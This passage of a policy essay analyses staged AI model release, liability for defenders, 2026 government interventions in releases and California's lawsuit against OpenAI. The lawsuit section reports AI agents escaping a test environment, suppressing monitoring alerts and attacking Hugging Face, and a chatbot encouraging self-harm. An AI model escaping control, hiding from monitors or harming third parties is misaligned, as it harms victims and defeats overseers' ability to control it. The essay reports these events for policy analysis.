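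If the regulator learns too, the best limit should loosen as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and tighten as it becomes more worried. For example, the regulator might let a laboratory go from 50 users to 500 after checking the records itself, but it would not raise the limit just because the laboratory said it was confident.

The limit also stops a developer with excellent evidence of safety until the regulator has seen enough to agree. This disadvantage is greater when the regulator is slow. Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that making the developer pay for harm afterwards reduces the conflict between developer and regulator but does not remove it, because the developer can pay only a limited amount.

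### Liability for the defenders

Liability can fall on those meant to use a head start as well as on the laboratory that provides it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A defender window gives the bank time to repair flaws before the attack begins, and liability for a breach determines how hard the bank works during that time.

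Gans finds that partial liability can be better for society than full liability, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws has a reason to hurry. Suppose full liability makes the bank spend 10 more on defence than half liability would. If the attacker didn't react, the extra repairs would prevent harm of 14. If the attacker hurries and this adds harm of 6, the bank spends 10 to prevent a net harm of 8, so half liability is better.

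The attacker cannot hurry in this way while it is shut out. If a longer window cut the harm caused by haste from 6 to 2, the extra defence would prevent 12 and be worth its cost. A longer window therefore calls for "weakly higher" liability, meaning the best level rises or stays the same. With a long enough window, full liability is best in Gans's main case, in which the bank's initial exposure is low. But a long window also delays everyone else's access, so a shorter window with partial liability may be better.

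Choosing the window and the level of liability together can lead to withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. Invented numbers can illustrate how the value of wide access affects the choice. As in an earlier repair example, open flaws would cause harm of 50 after a public release, and engineers remove 10% of the remaining harm each week. Each week of delay reduces the value of wide release by 3%.

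| Value of wide release | Best choice | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Withhold the model | 0 |
| 50 | Release after 12 weeks | 18 |
| 100 | Release after 5 weeks | 55 |
| 200 | Release immediately | 150 |

Gans likewise finds that more valuable access can justify a shorter window and weaker liability. If both sides get better at finding flaws, staging becomes the best choice in more circumstances, but the window need not get longer.

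This model describes how well defenders use a window, so we can't use it to work out how to make a laboratory offer one. Its conclusions also apply better to banks than to volunteers. A bank can hire engineers when a breach becomes more expensive, but unpaid maintainers facing the same liability would probably abandon their projects.

### Who held the option in the summer of 2026?

The US government intervened in several releases that summer. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

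On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both. They returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These measures differ in who could stop a release and in what anyone could learn from the delay.

| Measure | Who could stop the release? | What could the delay reveal? |
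|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | The laboratory | Results of government tests |
| Export-control order | The government | Only what somebody tested during the 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI formally, with government influence | Partners' experience over 13 days |
| Two-stage rule | The regulator | Results of a test designed for the decision |

When access is voluntary, the laboratory keeps the option and gets free information, but that information helps only if the laboratory bears enough of the harm to act on a warning. The full 30 days include 21 or 22 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the EU's code of practice. If the laboratory uses that time to prepare its launch, the tests need not cause any delay.

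The export-control order took the option away from Anthropic after the company had exercised it. It also stopped any learning from public use and removed defenders' access to Mythos 5 along with the public's access to Fable 5. Such a pause can be worthwhile only if it prevents serious harm or officials use it to test the models.

In the GPT-5.6 preview, the government approved the first users, much as in the first stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' rule. But there was no clear second stage, because OpenAI had already announced plans for a general release. The 20 or so partners could also reveal very little about misuse. Even if they had been a random sample, finding no problems among them would have ruled out only problems affecting more than about 15% of users.

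It is hard to know whether any of these delays produced useful findings. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

When a government controls a model's release, the option premium falls on the laboratory and its waiting customers, not on the government. Officials may also be blamed if a model they allowed causes a disaster. An agency that bears few of the losses from delay will tend to delay release too long, just as a laboratory that bears little of the harm tends to release too early. The two-stage rule avoids this only because its regulator counts everyone's benefits and harms. A fixed deadline for the second decision would help, provided the agency could still refuse release.

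The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for testing AI systems and developers to report serious incidents. Neither requirement makes a laboratory wait for approval before releasing a general-purpose model. From incident reports, a regulator can learn what people do with a model after release, which it cannot learn from a preview with vetted users. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished set-ups for particular uses, and not for the models inside them. A laboratory could therefore be unsure which model failures it has to report.

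### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning in law an interference with rights that a community shares.

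The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesman, who said that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

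The case tests liability for developing a model more than for releasing one. The agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, so a limited preview would not have prevented the attack. If California wins, laboratories will bear more of the harm from their own accidents. That would give them a reason to test more carefully, but it would do little to establish what they owe victims when a customer misuses a public model.

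The Florida Attorney General's suit bears more directly on the release decision. It alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed to market ahead of safety, disregarded experts' warnings, and released a version of ChatGPT that encouraged self-harm and violence. According to Boone, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California filed its case.

Damages for the actual harm at Hugging Face might be small, since the attackers reached five customer datasets. California is instead seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, the profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change the company's practices. The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If the court counted 80 violations by each entity, the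 maximum penalty would be $400,000, or about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate. If it instead counted a million misled customers for each entity, the maximum would be $5 billion.

The court orders may therefore matter more than the penalties. An order specifying how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests would work much like regulation, except that a judge would write the rules after an accident. The judge would need much of the technical knowledge that Guerreiro and colleagues assume a regulator has.

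The suit could also make laboratories less willing to look for problems, because it cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. But the state also objects that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. A ruling would encourage laboratories to look for problems and report them if it penalised concealment more heavily than discovery, but would discourage them if it treated every internal warning as proof of guilt.

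No court has yet decided between these possibilities. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had explained in his weekly newsletter why he sued. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.
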